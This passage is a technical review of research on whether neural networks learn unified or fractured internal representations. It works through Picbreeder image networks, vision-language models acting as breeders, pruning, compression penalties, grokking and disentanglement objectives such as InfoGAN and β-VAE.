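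The network sizes also need careful interpretation. Woolley and Stanley publish the best networks from half the runs for each target, including failed runs. For all six targets, these networks average 19 to 22 functions and 21 to 27 connections. They were about the same size whether the target was the Simple picture, whose original had 5 connections, or the butterfly, whose original had 75. The runs that failed to draw the skull ended with about 26 connections, fewer than half as many as the original skull network. This looks more like a typical size for the experiment's settings than a result of piecing a picture together, which should have produced larger networks for complicated targets. The Simple picture is a particularly unfair comparison because it came from Picbreeder's first generation, before its network had a chance to grow.

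Besides the target, the experiment also changed the population size, from 15 to 150, and it removed the users' taste along with their freedom to change direction. Woolley and Stanley also didn't sweep any weights, so their results concern the size of the networks, and a small network can still be entangled. Sweeping the weights of the 11 successful Crescent networks and the original would be a much more direct test.

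The study shows that small starting networks, mutation and Gaussian functions don't reliably give compact networks under every kind of selection. Kumar and colleagues take this as a hint that the open-ended search matters more than NEAT. That seems reasonable as a hint, but human taste would also explain the difference.

A fixed target may also do less damage if the search keeps a varied collection of pictures. *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?* proposed this for algorithms that preserve many good but different solutions, and *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* cites that paper as evidence that such variety helps to reach Picbreeder images. If so, the damage would come from discarding useful intermediate pictures, which a search can avoid while keeping its target.

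### Vision-language models as breeders

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* replaced Picbreeder's users with a vision-language model, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, an agent looked at 100 pictures from a shared archive and either chose one to continue from or started afresh. It then bred 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations and published one. Fresh copies of the model rated the published pictures from 1 to 5, and these ratings affected which pictures later agents saw. Each experiment had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated it six times.

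Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by the company where several of the researchers worked, correctly describes the search as having no target image. It also describes the search as having no explicit definition of progress, but the agents' instructions included the goal of evolving "images that resemble familiar real-world objects". This goal is much looser than copying one skull, but Picbreeder's users had no such instruction.

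The researchers measured how well each archive covered a list of 1,824 everyday nouns, and how widely its pictures and their captions were spread. Higher scores are better on all three measures.

| Who selected the pictures | Match to nouns | Spread of pictures | Spread of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| Agents, standard settings | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
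| People | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

With standard settings, the agents produced more recognisable pictures than random choice did, but hardly more variety. They kept returning to the same parents and often published near-copies, including many foxes. Giving each agent one of 1,000 short personality descriptions, such as a liking for whirlpools, brought the variety close to the human level. Some of that variety had little value, since 10% to 20% of these archives was busy patterns the researchers couldn't interpret.

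The agents also took smaller steps than humans did. One line bred by humans went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car. A line bred by agents reached its car through an abstract bird, a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. If large changes of direction help produce separate controls, the agents' networks should have fewer such controls.

The researchers checked this on one skull. They added values from −1 to 1 to each weight in turn and displayed the sweeps that changed the most pixels. The picture changed fairly smoothly and mostly still looked like a skull, whereas the gradient-trained skull from the earlier study had broken up. But they found no weight that only opened the mouth or closed an eye. They place the network between the gradient-trained copy and the human-bred original, which fits the prediction.

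One skull is very little evidence, and this one was not typical of the main experiment. It came from a run with a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, whose archives were mostly abstract patterns. Choosing the sweeps with the largest changes may also have hidden some clean controls, because a wink changes few pixels and would rarely be selected.

The researchers acknowledge two further problems with the comparison to gradient training. The agent-bred network grew through NEAT while the gradient-trained network had fixed wiring, and the two networks drew different skulls. The second problem is easy to fix by using gradient training to copy the agents' skull, as Kumar and colleagues did with the human-bred skull.

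Even a perfect version of this experiment would not rule out the influence of human taste. Vision-language models learn from people's pictures and captions, so they may well share our preference for symmetric, recognisable things. Sweeping the networks in the random-choice archives would be more useful, because it would show how much order comes from NEAT and its functions when taste doesn't guide the choices. According to the paper's description, the new system also left the Gaussian out of its hidden neurons. This is only a weak test of built-in symmetry, because the cosine was still available and also has the same value at *u* and −*u*.

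### Rewarding structure without a target picture

A search can also have an explicit objective without a target picture. In *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure*, Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues (2026) evolved CPPNs to maximise a measure of how much new structure appears when the parts of a picture are considered together.

Their definition uses compression. For a whole *x* with parts *a* and *b*, let *mₓ*, *mₐ* and *m_b* be the models that give the shortest descriptions of each, counting the length of the model itself. The new structure is

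*C* = *K*(*mₓ* | *mₐ*, *m_b*),

the length of the shortest program that produces the model of the whole from the models of the parts. Two unrelated pictures side by side score close to zero, because the joint model just contains both of the separate ones. A whole scores higher if a pattern becomes worth describing only once the parts are together. For example, a programmer might write a reusable function only after noticing the same code in two files.

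Nobody can compute *K* exactly, so Elmoznino and colleagues fitted small neural networks to patches of each picture. They estimated how much the networks for four neighbouring patches had to learn before they could jointly match the network for the larger patch. They evolved 200 CPPNs at a time for 600 generations with NEAT, using settings very similar to Picbreeder's. In a second set of runs, they rewarded the total amount of structure, wherever it came from. They did three runs with each reward.

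The two rewards produced networks with similar depth and similar numbers of neurons and connections. But under the compositional reward, more hidden neurons fed several later ones, and the networks had more distinct paths from input to output. The pictures produced under this reward had repeated shapes and consistent colours, while the other reward often produced stacks of unrelated coloured bands.

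This is some evidence against the idea that any fixed objective leads to disconnected parts. The evidence about separate controls is much weaker, because the main results include no weight sweeps. Reusing a neuron can unify a pattern, but it can also entangle features that should vary independently. The two rewards also led to different pictures, and a picture with repeated motifs may need more neuron reuse than a stack of bands, regardless of how the search finds it.

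### Testing the order directly

Elmoznino and colleagues also suggest that the Picbreeder results could be explained by structure in the skull's ancestry that is missing from the finished skull. A network trained only on the final picture would never be exposed to that structure. Kumar and colleagues make a similar argument, and neither group reports the simple experiment that this explanation suggests.

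An experimenter could take the layered skull network with random weights and train it by gradient descent on the ancestors in order, from generation 12 to generation 74. They would train other copies on the same pictures in a shuffled order, or on only the final skull, for the same total number of steps. All the copies would have the same functions and search method, so any consistent difference between the ordered and shuffled copies would come from the order. Another pair, one ordered and one shuffled, would start small and gain neurons during training.

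If order is enough, the ordered copies should respond to sweeps more like the evolved skull, even at full size. If small size forces symmetry into a single representation, order should help mainly in the networks that grow. If neither order nor growth helps, a more likely explanation would be selection by people, or the tendency of selection to favor networks that tolerate mutation.

Some evidence suggests that gradient descent can find better structure without an evolutionary history. Sheppard and colleagues obtained more symmetric hidden images by adding a second training objective, though not from every random start. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* reports organised networks within a limited range of depths and numbers of connections. Discovering symmetry early may therefore be one of several good routes.

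Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to language models, which are trained on arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model that needs some arithmetic for calculus before it has learned arithmetic properly might develop a separate, makeshift version. They don't think reordering the data would fully solve this, because nobody could work out the best order for billions of items, such as whether toasters should come before ovens. They also note that people can reorganise what they know after learning it in a poor order, as when someone realises that two maps show the same place.

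## Changing gradient training to obtain separate controls

Gradient descent produced the disorganised copies of the skull, butterfly and apple in networks where every neuron received connections from the whole previous layer and the loss measured only pixel errors. Changing these conditions might give better structure without breeding. In 2026, *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* changed the wiring and the number of layers, while Sheppard and colleagues changed the loss.

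### Starting from the evolved wiring

In the study that changed the wiring, the researchers first retrained a layered network with its evolved connections. They kept the weights of 0, which mark missing connections, and the weights of 1, which the identity neurons use, and drew the rest at random. Under some training settings, many of the network's hidden images became symmetric.

The wiring alone could explain much of this symmetry. A Gaussian neuron that receives only the horizontal coordinate *x* produces a symmetric image whatever its weight, even a random starting one. If *x* reached the rest of the network only through such neurons, the picture would be symmetric before training began. (The evolved skull isn't perfectly symmetric, so its wiring must also carry *x* by another route.) Gradient descent may therefore have kept a regularity that the wiring made easy, which is less impressive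 than discovering one.

This result seems to conflict with an earlier one, in which Kumar and colleagues trained the skull's original, irregular network from random weights three times and it got stuck in a poor solution each time. An irregular network and its layered version perform the same computation, so if the zeros and ones stay fixed during training, the two experiments adjust the same weights and can reach the same pictures. The difference in results would then have to come from the optimizer, the starting weights or the training settings.

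However, the researchers say they kept the zeros and ones when they restarted the network, but do not say that these weights stayed fixed afterwards. If the zeros could change, gradient descent was training a fully connected network that only started out sparse, and the extra connections may have helped it get past the poor solutions.

The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns the quality of the picture and the other the symmetry of the hidden images, and a network could have symmetric hidden images while drawing a bad skull. Neither group recovered the evolved solution. Fully connected networks fit the picture easily but end up disorganised, while sparse ones have a better chance of being organised but are hard to train. An obvious compromise is to train a fully connected network and then remove parts of it.

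### Removing neurons with similar images

People normally prune networks to save memory or computing time. The method in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, similarity-based pruning, aims for better structure instead. It assumes that the trained network already contains some well-organised features, which redundant neurons obscure. The procedure is:

1. Train the fully connected network to draw the picture.
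2. In each layer, record every neuron's hidden image as a list of numbers, *f*ₖ, with one number per pixel.
3. For every pair of neurons in the layer, compute the cosine similarity, *S*ₖⱼ = (*f*ₖ · *f*ⱼ) / (‖*f*ₖ‖ ‖*f*ⱼ‖). This is 1 if the two images are the same apart from a positive scaling, and 0 if they have no overlap in this sense.
4. Match each neuron with the one most similar to it, and keep the pair if their similarity exceeds a threshold.
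5. Go through the pairs. If neither neuron is gone yet, pick one of the two at random and set all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero.
6. Continue training the surviving weights from their current values, then repeat from step 2.

The skull network started with 5,477 weights, had 1,404 after one round, and ended with 343. Each reduction left about a quarter of the weights, as we would expect from removing half the neurons in every layer, since a connection remains only if the neurons at both ends do.

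The rule labels many neurons redundant because its similarity threshold is low. The threshold is 1 divided by the number of active neurons in the layer, so with 20 active neurons it is 0.05, and two images can exceed that while looking almost nothing alike. The rule also misses some redundancy. If one neuron's image is the exact negative of another's, their similarity is −1 and the rule doesn't count them as redundant, even though the next layer could use either one by flipping the sign of a weight.

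With such a low threshold, the method may work mainly by making the layers narrower. A narrow layer has less room for one group of neurons to draw the left eye and another to draw the right. The experiments lack a control that removes half the neurons in each layer at random, rather than by similarity, and then trains the network for just as long. If these networks were equally well organised, the similarity calculation would be unnecessary.

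The researchers also found that the hidden features of their pruned networks were closer to orthogonal, meaning they overlapped less. I give this little weight as independent evidence, because removing one neuron from each overlapping pair directly reduces overlap.

### How the pruned networks scored

The researchers compared their method with three standard pruning methods. The Lottery Ticket method repeatedly removes the smallest weights and resets the rest to their starting values. Wanda scores each weight by its size and the strength of its input, and LLM-Pruner removes whole groups of connected weights. For the skull, these methods left 1,452, 1,404 and 1,397 weights, close to the 1,404 left by one round of similarity-based pruning.

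They also tried two optimizers, Adam and Muon. Muon adjusts each update so that it changes a layer's weights by similar amounts in many directions instead of mostly along a few. It does this by repeating an approximation, and the researchers ran it with 5 or 20 repetitions. The table gives the share of weights that passed their sweep test, in which a vision-language model judges the picture after a fixed change to one weight.

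| Network | Skull | Butterfly | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the three standard methods | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Adam | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon (5) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Similarity-based pruning, Muon (20) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Original evolved networks | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

The last row appears to be the evolved networks. The researchers describe three pruning methods that scored zero and three versions of their own that improved with better optimization, so only the original networks could have the highest scores.

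Similarity-based pruning outperforms the standard methods on all three pictures, but its best networks score only 29% to 42% as high as the evolved networks. The test's fixed step of 0.5 may explain part of that gap. This is because the trained networks' weights start with a typical size of only 0.22 in a layer of about 20 neurons, while Picbreeder's could be as large as 3.

The zeros also need careful interpretation. Wanda was designed for pruning without further training, and the paper doesn't specify how long the networks from the standard methods trained after pruning. If they trained for less time than the others, the others' extra training could explain some of the difference.

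The researchers attribute the improvement from Adam to Muon to better optimization, since Muon also reached a lower pixel error. Lower error alone can't explain the improvement, because the gradient-trained copies made by Kumar and colleagues matched their targets almost perfectly and were still disorganized. The researchers suggest elsewhere in the paper that Muon's more even updates might themselves lead neurons to develop different functions. Someone could test these explanations by stopping a Muon run when its pixel error matches that of the finished Adam network and comparing the two networks.

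### One layer too many

The same researchers added or removed up to three layers, keeping the pruning and training settings the same. For each picture, the score peaked at one depth and fell quickly on both sides. The skull network did best with 12 layers, and the hidden images for 11 and 13 layers were disorganised.

Such a sharp peak is surprising, because a network with 13 layers can do everything that one with 12 can if one layer passes its values on unchanged. Gradient descent may not find that solution, but it is not obvious why a single extra layer would make the search so much harder.

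The apparent effect of depth may come from how the activation functions are arranged across layers. The 12-layer network, including the mix of Gaussian, sine and identity neurons in each layer, came from the evolved skull, and adding or removing a layer disturbs this arrangement. If the arrangement matters more than the depth, shuffling the functions among the layers of a 12-layer network should do as much damage as removing a layer.

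The peak could also be due to chance. It appeared with every optimizer the researchers tried, which makes this less likely, but they don't report repeating the depth experiment from different random weights. Without repeats, we can't tell whether the differences between 11, 12 and 13 layers are larger than the difference between two 12-layer runs.

The best depth also has to be found for each new picture. The researchers noticed that pictures that compress poorly as PNG files tend to need more layers, and fitted a straight line to the three Picbreeder pictures. They used a band of six layers on either side of this line as a guide for other pictures, and found that the best depth usually fell within it. The guide is rough because the band covers 13 depths, while the peak is only one layer wide.

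With this search, the method also produced some organised networks for pictures that had never been on Picbreeder, including a car and a cat. Their hidden images were often symmetric, and the printed weight sweeps, which are a selection, change the pictures in recognisable ways. This is useful evidence because no evolved network existed to supply the wiring. Results were weaker for a scene with a red cube and a yellow sphere, where the network only partly separated the objects, and for photographs of a real butterfly.

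### Counting the organised solutions

The researchers also offer a mathematical explanation for why depth and width matter so much. Suppose that drawing a picture takes *P* basic parts, and that the network has *L* layers of *W* neurons. Many settings of the weights draw the picture well, and only some of them are organised. Let ρ be the organised share, measured by volume in the space of all possible weights. Their calculation gives

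ρ ≤ *W*! / ((*W* − *P*)! × *W*^(*PL*)).

This limit falls quickly as the network gets wider, because there are far more ways to spread the parts over many neurons than to give each part its own neuron.

For three parts, the predicted best network has six neurons in each of two layers, and the limit of ρ is 120/46,656, or about 0.0026. This contradicts one of the researchers' explanations for why gradient descent succeeds at this size, which is that ρ approaches 1, so nearly every solution is organised. They may still be right that extra width makes organised solutions rarer, but that doesn't explain why gradient descent would find them even in the predicted best network.

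They tested the theory on small networks that draw combinations of striped patterns. The share of runs that ended with an organised network was highest at the predicted width of six and fell as the layers got wider. The effect of depth was much less sharp than for the skull, with good results from about two to four layers. This task is also easier than a CPPN's, because the inputs list which patterns are present. The factors are already separated and the network only has to avoid mixing them, whereas a CPPN has to build an eye or a stem from coordinates.

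In the same experiment, organised networks were less sensitive to small random changes in their weights. If every weight changes by a random amount with variance σ², the average rise in error at a solution is approximately

(σ²/2) × (the sum of the second derivatives of the error with respect to each weight),

and this sum was smaller for the organised networks. Low sensitivity would make the sweeps of a network look less chaotic. It isn't the same as separate control, though, since a weight that cleanly opens a skull's mouth changes the picture and therefore raises the error.

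### Penalising activations that are hard to compress

Sheppard and colleagues added a second term to the loss without changing the wiring or depth. They noticed that hidden images in Picbreeder networks are simple and regular, and reasoned that a small network should be able to learn to compress them. Training the main network to keep its activations compressible while it learns the picture may make those activations more regular.

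The small network is an autoencoder, which learns to compress its input into a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. Sheppard and colleagues call it a unified factored organizer, or UFO. They rescale each neuron's activations to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before passing them to the UFO. Otherwise the main network could lower the penalty just by making all its activations tiny.

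The main network then minimises

*L* = *L*_task + λ(*t*) *L*_aux, with *L*_aux = (1/*Kn*) Σₖ ‖*r̂*ₖ − *r*ₖ‖².

Here *L*_task is the usual pixel error, *r*₁ to *r*_K are the *K* lists of *n* activations, and *r̂*ₖ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of *r*ₖ. The factor λ(*t*) sets the strength of the penalty at training step *t*. For the butterfly, it stays at zero for 1,000 steps and then rises until step 5,000, so that the network can begin to learn the picture before the penalty applies.

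The penalty has two versions. In the neuron version, each list is one neuron's complete hidden image, and the autoencoder compresses all 65,536 values into two numbers. It also receives the neuron's layer and activation function. In the layer version, each list holds a whole layer's activations at one pixel, and the autoencoder compresses them into four numbers.

Each training step has two updates:

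1. Adjust the main network to lower *L*, while the autoencoder stays fixed.
2. Adjust the autoencoder to reconstruct the activations better, while the main network stays fixed. Use only the activations that it already reconstructs best.

The second update selects pixels to keep the autoencoder from adapting to the main network's most irregular activations. These have the largest reconstruction errors, so an ordinary update would concentrate on them, and the pressure to make them regular would weaken. In the neuron version, the autoencoder learns from the best-reconstructed 25% of each image's pixels. In the layer version, it starts with all the pixels and narrows to the best-reconstructed 10% over 20,000 steps.

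This loss has no explicit term for symmetry, eyes or wings. The neuron version rewards a network whose hidden images all belong to one simple family, which the network can easily achieve by having many neurons draw nearly the same image. Similarity-based pruning removes such repetition. Both methods can produce symmetric hidden images, so symmetry doesn't seem to require having few repeated images.

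The layer version can't distinguish a factored layer from an entangled one that differs only by a rotation. Suppose two layers differ in the same way as generators A and B, and the two factors are independent and vary equally. An autoencoder can undo the rotation in its first layer of weights and restore it in its last, so its lowest possible error is the same for both layers, and the organizer doesn't directly favor the factored one.

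### The butterfly with a compression penalty

Sheppard and colleagues tried both the neuron version and the layer version on the layered butterfly network. More of the hidden images were symmetric than in the network trained on pixel error alone. The neuron version produced many near-repeats of simple patterns, while many neurons in the layer version emphasised the butterfly's main shape.

The improvement depended on the random starting weights and on settings that Sheppard and colleagues found by trial and error. With the penalty, both featured networks reproduce the small body of the butterfly slightly less accurately than the ordinary copy does, and an appendix shows other runs that fit the butterfly much worse. The featured networks are successful examples, and Sheppard and colleagues do not report how often a run succeeds.

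The larger gap in the evidence is that neither the main text nor the appendices include weight sweeps of these networks. Because the hidden images are symmetric, some weights probably now change both wings together. But a few lopsided images that cancel each other out could still make some sweeps damage one wing. Even if every sweep kept the wings matched, the network might have no separate control for the body or for the colour. Sweeping every weight of a CPPN takes little work and would show much more directly whether the network has separate controls.

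Compression isn't the only possible measure of regularity. Sheppard and colleagues also mention an undergraduate thesis by Kevin Xu at the University of Texas at Austin, *Measuring and Mitigating Fractured Entangled Representations in Neural Networks* (2026), which applies total variation to the activations of picture-drawing networks. Total variation adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

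TV(*h*) = Σ |*h*(*i* + 1, *j*) − *h*(*i*, *j*)| + |*h*(*i*, *j* + 1) − *h*(*i*, *j*)|.

Total variation is high for the fine, erratic patterns common in gradient-trained copies and low for smooth images, even lopsided ones. Along one row of pixels, a single eye that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back has a total variation of 2, while a matching pair of eyes has 4. A penalty on total variation alone would therefore favour a neuron that draws one eye over one that draws both. It could remove the noise from a fractured network without making it any less fractured.

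### Whether regular activations help a network generalise

For a numerical test without pictures, Sheppard and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic, *x*/*y* is the number *z* between 0 and 96 for which *z* × *y* leaves the same remainder as *x* when divided by 97. For example, 1/2 = 49, because 49 × 2 = 98, which leaves a remainder of 1. The transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems, and the researchers checked its answers on the other half every 1,000 steps.

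Networks trained on this task often learn the training problems quickly, do no better than guessing on the others for a long time, and then rather suddenly start getting them right, which researchers call grokking. The change is less sudden inside the network. Sheppard and colleagues drew each neuron's response to every pair of *x* and *y* as an image, much like a CPPN's hidden images, and faint regular patterns were visible long before the answers improved.

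Kumar and colleagues suggested that grokking might sometimes turn a fractured representation into a unified one. If so, a penalty that favours regular activations should make grokking happen sooner. Sheppard and colleagues applied their penalty either to the neurons or to the attention weights, which determine how much the transformer uses each earlier symbol when it predicts the answer. They also tested the penalty with and without weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks all the weights slightly at each step and is known to speed up grokking.

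The table shows the median number of steps a network took to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen problems, and the number of runs out of eight that succeeded.

| Penalty applied to | With weight decay | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 98,000 (8) | 1,255,000 (8) |
| Each attention connection separately | 8,000 (8) | 11,000 (6) |
| A layer's attention weights together | 13,000 (8) | 16,000 (8) |
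| Each neuron separately | 48,000 (7) | no median (1) |
| A layer's neurons together | 31,000 (8) | 66,000 (8) |

Without weight decay, the fastest version cut the median by a factor of 114, but two of its eight runs had still not generalised after 4 million steps, while all eight runs without a penalty had. Penalising a layer's attention weights together was almost as fast and generalised in every run, so it seems the better choice.

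Computation falls less than the number of steps does, because each step now involves a second network. When the penalty treats each component separately, the autoencoder needs a position for each of the 9,312 problems. Going by the published layer sizes, it has about 2.4 million weights, compared with roughly 0.4 million in the transformer. Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that this version can't scale to large domains in its present form.

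Their control experiments also raise a question about why the penalty works. In one of them, the autoencoder kept its random starting weights throughout, so it couldn't learn anything about the transformer's activations. When applied to a layer's neurons together, with weight decay, this fixed autoencoder still reduced the median from 98,000 steps to 41,000. The trained one reached 31,000, so about 85% of the reduction didn't require the autoencoder to learn. For attention weights, the fixed version reached 33,000 and the trained one 13,000. Learning helps, but much of the benefit seems to come from forcing the activations through any narrow bottleneck. (The fixed autoencoder did badly when it treated attention connections separately, with only one successful run.)

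A network that gets 99% of unseen problems right, when guessing would get about 1%, must have learned something from the training problems that also applies to the others, rather than just memorising answers. This is better evidence of a shared method than a perfect copy of the skull, because the researchers checked that copy only on pixels used in training. It doesn't prove that the network has only one method, because several partial rules could together cover the unseen problems.

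Faster grokking is also not specific evidence of a unified representation. Weight decay alone cuts the median from 1,255,000 steps to 98,000, and Sheppard and colleagues cite another method that speeds up grokking by amplifying the slowly changing part of the gradient. If faster grokking reliably indicated better structure, weight decay should also make a skull copy more organised. None of the three groups reports testing this.

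The division results are even less informative about separate controls, because each answer is a single number with no independent properties comparable to mouth opening and head width. Even if a network solved every problem with one shared method, that would be weak evidence about whether the same penalty would separate a skull's mouth from its eyes.

A closer equivalent for pictures would be to hide part of the butterfly during training, such as the pattern on most of the right wing, and see whether the network fills it in to match the left. A network trained without the compression penalty would probably draw something unrelated there, because its loss doesn't include the missing pixels. If a network trained with the penalty drew the matching pattern, that would be good evidence that it had represented the symmetry once. Testing whether it could also move the wings without moving the body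 would still require a sweep.

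## Training objectives that push latent dimensions apart

A penalty on a CPPN's hidden images can affect its controls only indirectly. Generators with a latent vector can be trained more directly, because the objective can include the latent dimensions themselves. Each objective below rewards a statistical property that separate controls usually have, in the hope that training will produce separate controls. None of the objectives are defined in terms of specific features, such as a mouth or a head.

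### InfoGAN

A GAN trains two networks against each other. The generator turns random numbers into pictures, and the discriminator tries to distinguish those pictures from real ones. The training objective doesn't determine what each random number does, so one number can affect many factors at once.

*InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) splits the generator's input into ordinary noise, *z*, and a short latent code, *c*, meant to control the meaningful factors. Its training objective rewards high mutual information between the code and the picture, *I*(*c*; *G*(*z*, *c*)), so that *c* can be recovered from the picture. Without this reward, the generator could produce pictures that don't depend on *c*.

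Computing this exactly requires the true probability of each code given a picture, which nobody knows. Chen and colleagues therefore trained another network, *Q*, to guess the code, and used

*L_I* = E[log *Q*(*c* | *x*)] + *H*(*c*) ≤ *I*(*c*; *G*(*z*, *c*)).

Here *H*(*c*) is the entropy of the code, and the gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and *Q*'s guesses. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative. Training raises *L_I* by improving *Q*'s guesses and making the effects of the code easier to see. The full objective is the usual GAN objective minus λ*L_I*. The generator and *Q* minimise this full objective, while the discriminator maximises it. *Q* shares most of its layers with the discriminator, so it adds little computation.

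For handwritten digits, Chen and colleagues used one code with ten possible values and two continuous codes between −1 and 1. The bound for the ten-valued code quickly reached its maximum of ln 10, about 2.30 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound stayed low in an ordinary GAN with the same guessing network attached. Changing the ten-valued code mostly changed which digit appeared. When the researchers matched each value to a digit, the code classified real digits with 5% error. One continuous code changed the digits' slant and the other changed their width. Both still gave sensible digits when swept from −2 to 2, twice the range used in training.

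The method used no labels, but choosing a code with exactly ten values did give it a strong hint about digits.

On rendered 3D faces, InfoGAN's sweeps showed separate codes for left-right pose, vertical angle, lighting and face width. However, the researchers chose the printed sweeps from five runs, picking those that most resembled earlier results obtained with labels. They also used different training settings for pose, vertical angle and lighting, and took face width from the same network as lighting. The sweeps therefore show that InfoGAN can find a code for each factor, but not that any one network has all four.

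The objective also only weakly favors separate controls. Toy generator A has one control for the mouth and one for the head, while toy generator B has the same controls rotated by 45°, so each changes both features. If the codes follow a standard normal distribution, A and B produce the same distribution of faces and their codes are equally easy to recover, so the two generators score the same. InfoGAN's uniform codes help a little, because A's faces would fill an upright square of mouth and head values and B's would fill a tilted one. The discriminator could then reject B if real faces filled the upright square, but real factors are rarely spread so evenly.

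### The VAE and β-VAE

A VAE limits how much information the latent vector can carry. For each picture *x*, the encoder outputs a mean μ*ⱼ* and a standard deviation σ*ⱼ* for every latent dimension. The decoder receives a random sample,

*zⱼ* = μ*ⱼ* + σ*ⱼ*ε*ⱼ*,

where each ε*ⱼ* is separate standard normal noise. β-VAE, which appeared in 2017, trains the two networks to maximise

E[log *p*(*x* | *z*)] − β *D*_KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)).

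The first term is high when the decoder reproduces the picture accurately from the noisy sample. The second penalises the distance between the encoder's distribution for this picture, *q*(*z* | *x*), and a fixed standard normal distribution, *p*(*z*). Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE. For each dimension, the penalty before multiplying by β is

½(μ*ⱼ*² + σ*ⱼ*² − ln σ*ⱼ*² − 1).

The penalty is zero if μ*ⱼ* = 0 and σ*ⱼ* = 1 for every picture, so that the dimension is pure noise and gives the decoder no information. With μ*ⱼ* = 1 and σ*ⱼ* = 0.1, the penalty is 2.3 nats. Setting β to 4 raises this to 9.2, so using the dimension this way is worthwhile only if it improves the first term by more than 9.2 nats. Raising β therefore switches off dimensions that do not improve the pictures enough.

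The ordinary VAE spread a blob's position over four latent dimensions. When Burgess and colleagues raised β to 150, the model used only two, and small steps along either one moved the blob only slightly. They attribute this smoothness to the noise in the latent vectors. If noise makes the decoder confuse two nearby vectors, the reconstruction error is smallest when those vectors represent similar pictures.

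The penalty should also discourage one kind of fracture. Suppose that every mouth in the data is symmetric. A VAE could store the opening of each half in its own dimension, as generator C does, but it would then encode the same information twice and incur a larger penalty than if it used one dimension for both halves.

A high β makes a VAE lose detail. In experiments by Lang and colleagues on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the β-VAE's reconstruction error was 19.58, compared with 10.16 for the ordinary VAE. The β-VAE also kept only one informative dimension, too few to control different factors separately, while the ordinary VAE kept up to ten.

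On handwritten digits, their method counted 14 informative dimensions for β-VAE and 10 for the ordinary VAE, although β-VAE's error was again higher (5.11 against 3.28). The count of 14 is doubtful because the method splits the dimensions into two groups by their penalties and counts the higher group, even if all the penalties are tiny. β-VAE's error was also the same in every run to two decimal places, as we would expect if every dimension had collapsed and the decoder always drew the same average digit.

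No value of β works well in general, because the size of the reconstruction term depends on the data and on how the error is measured. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, used a β of 4 for small white shapes and 0.0001 for a simple dataset with three numbers per example. On the simple dataset, even the ordinary β of 1 switched off dimensions the network needed.

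Burgess and colleagues proposed relaxing the limit during training instead. They replaced the penalty with

γ |*D*_KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) − *C*|,

where the target *C* rises gradually from zero. The idea is that the network first learns the factor that improves the pictures most, then adds others as it gains capacity.

They tested this on pictures of small white shapes from a dataset called dSprites. Below about 5 nats, the network used only the shape's position. It began to use size at about 6 nats, and later added the type of shape and its rotation. This is good evidence about the order in which factors become worth storing, but it doesn't show that a network would discover them, because the researchers supplied the true factors as inputs. The schedule for *C* also needs tuning. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic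 Feedback* (2024) describes such schedules as hard to control across datasets, and uses a diffusion model to increase the capacity automatically.

### Penalising only the dependence between dimensions

Raising β is a blunt method because the penalty combines three things. Averaged over all the pictures, it equals

*I*(*x*; *z*) + *D*_KL(*q*(*z*) ‖ Πⱼ *q*(*zⱼ*)) + Σⱼ *D*_KL(*q*(*zⱼ*) ‖ *p*(*zⱼ*)),

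where *q*(*z*) is the distribution of latent vectors across the whole dataset.

- *I*(*x*; *z*) is the information that the latent vector carries about the picture. The decoder needs this information.
- The middle part is the total correlation, which is zero only if the dimensions are statistically independent of each other.
- The last part measures how far each dimension, taken alone, is from a standard normal distribution.

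β-VAE multiplies all three by β, so it discourages useful information along with dependence. FactorVAE keeps the ordinary VAE objective and adds an extra penalty on total correlation. β-TCVAE, from the paper that introduced the mutual information gap, splits the penalty as above and gives more weight to the middle part. Both methods therefore put pressure on the dimensions to be independent without putting extra pressure on the decoder to do without information.

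The extra penalty can help in the earlier example of four equally common faces, where mouth and head are each −1 or 1. In A, the two controls are independent, so the total correlation is 0. In B, one control is 0 whenever the other is ±1.41, so knowing one reveals something about the other. The total correlation in B is 1 bit, so the penalty favours A.

However, if mouth opening and head width are normally distributed with equal variance, B's controls are independent too. Both generators then have zero total correlation, so they receive the same penalty. Separate controls for independent factors must be independent, but independence doesn't guarantee that the controls are separate.

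On dSprites, *IB-GAN* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which describes a method from 2021, reports average FactorVAE scores of 0.61 for the ordinary VAE, 0.69 for β-VAE, 0.79 for β-TCVAE and 0.81 for FactorVAE. The extra penalty seems to help here, although this score can miss a 30° rotation of the controls.

Lang and colleagues combined these ideas in 2026 into a single loss, to be minimised:

reconstruction error + β |*D*_KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*)) − *C*| + γ × total correlation.

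The combined method reduces to β-VAE when γ and *C* are 0, and to FactorVAE when β is 1 and *C* is 0. On the celebrity photographs, it kept up to 14 informative dimensions with an error of 11.07, while FactorVAE kept 8 with an error of 10.36. On digits, the combined method had the lowest error of the six methods, 3.10. A moderate advantage is not surprising, because the combined method includes several of the others as special cases and should be able to match them with careful tuning.

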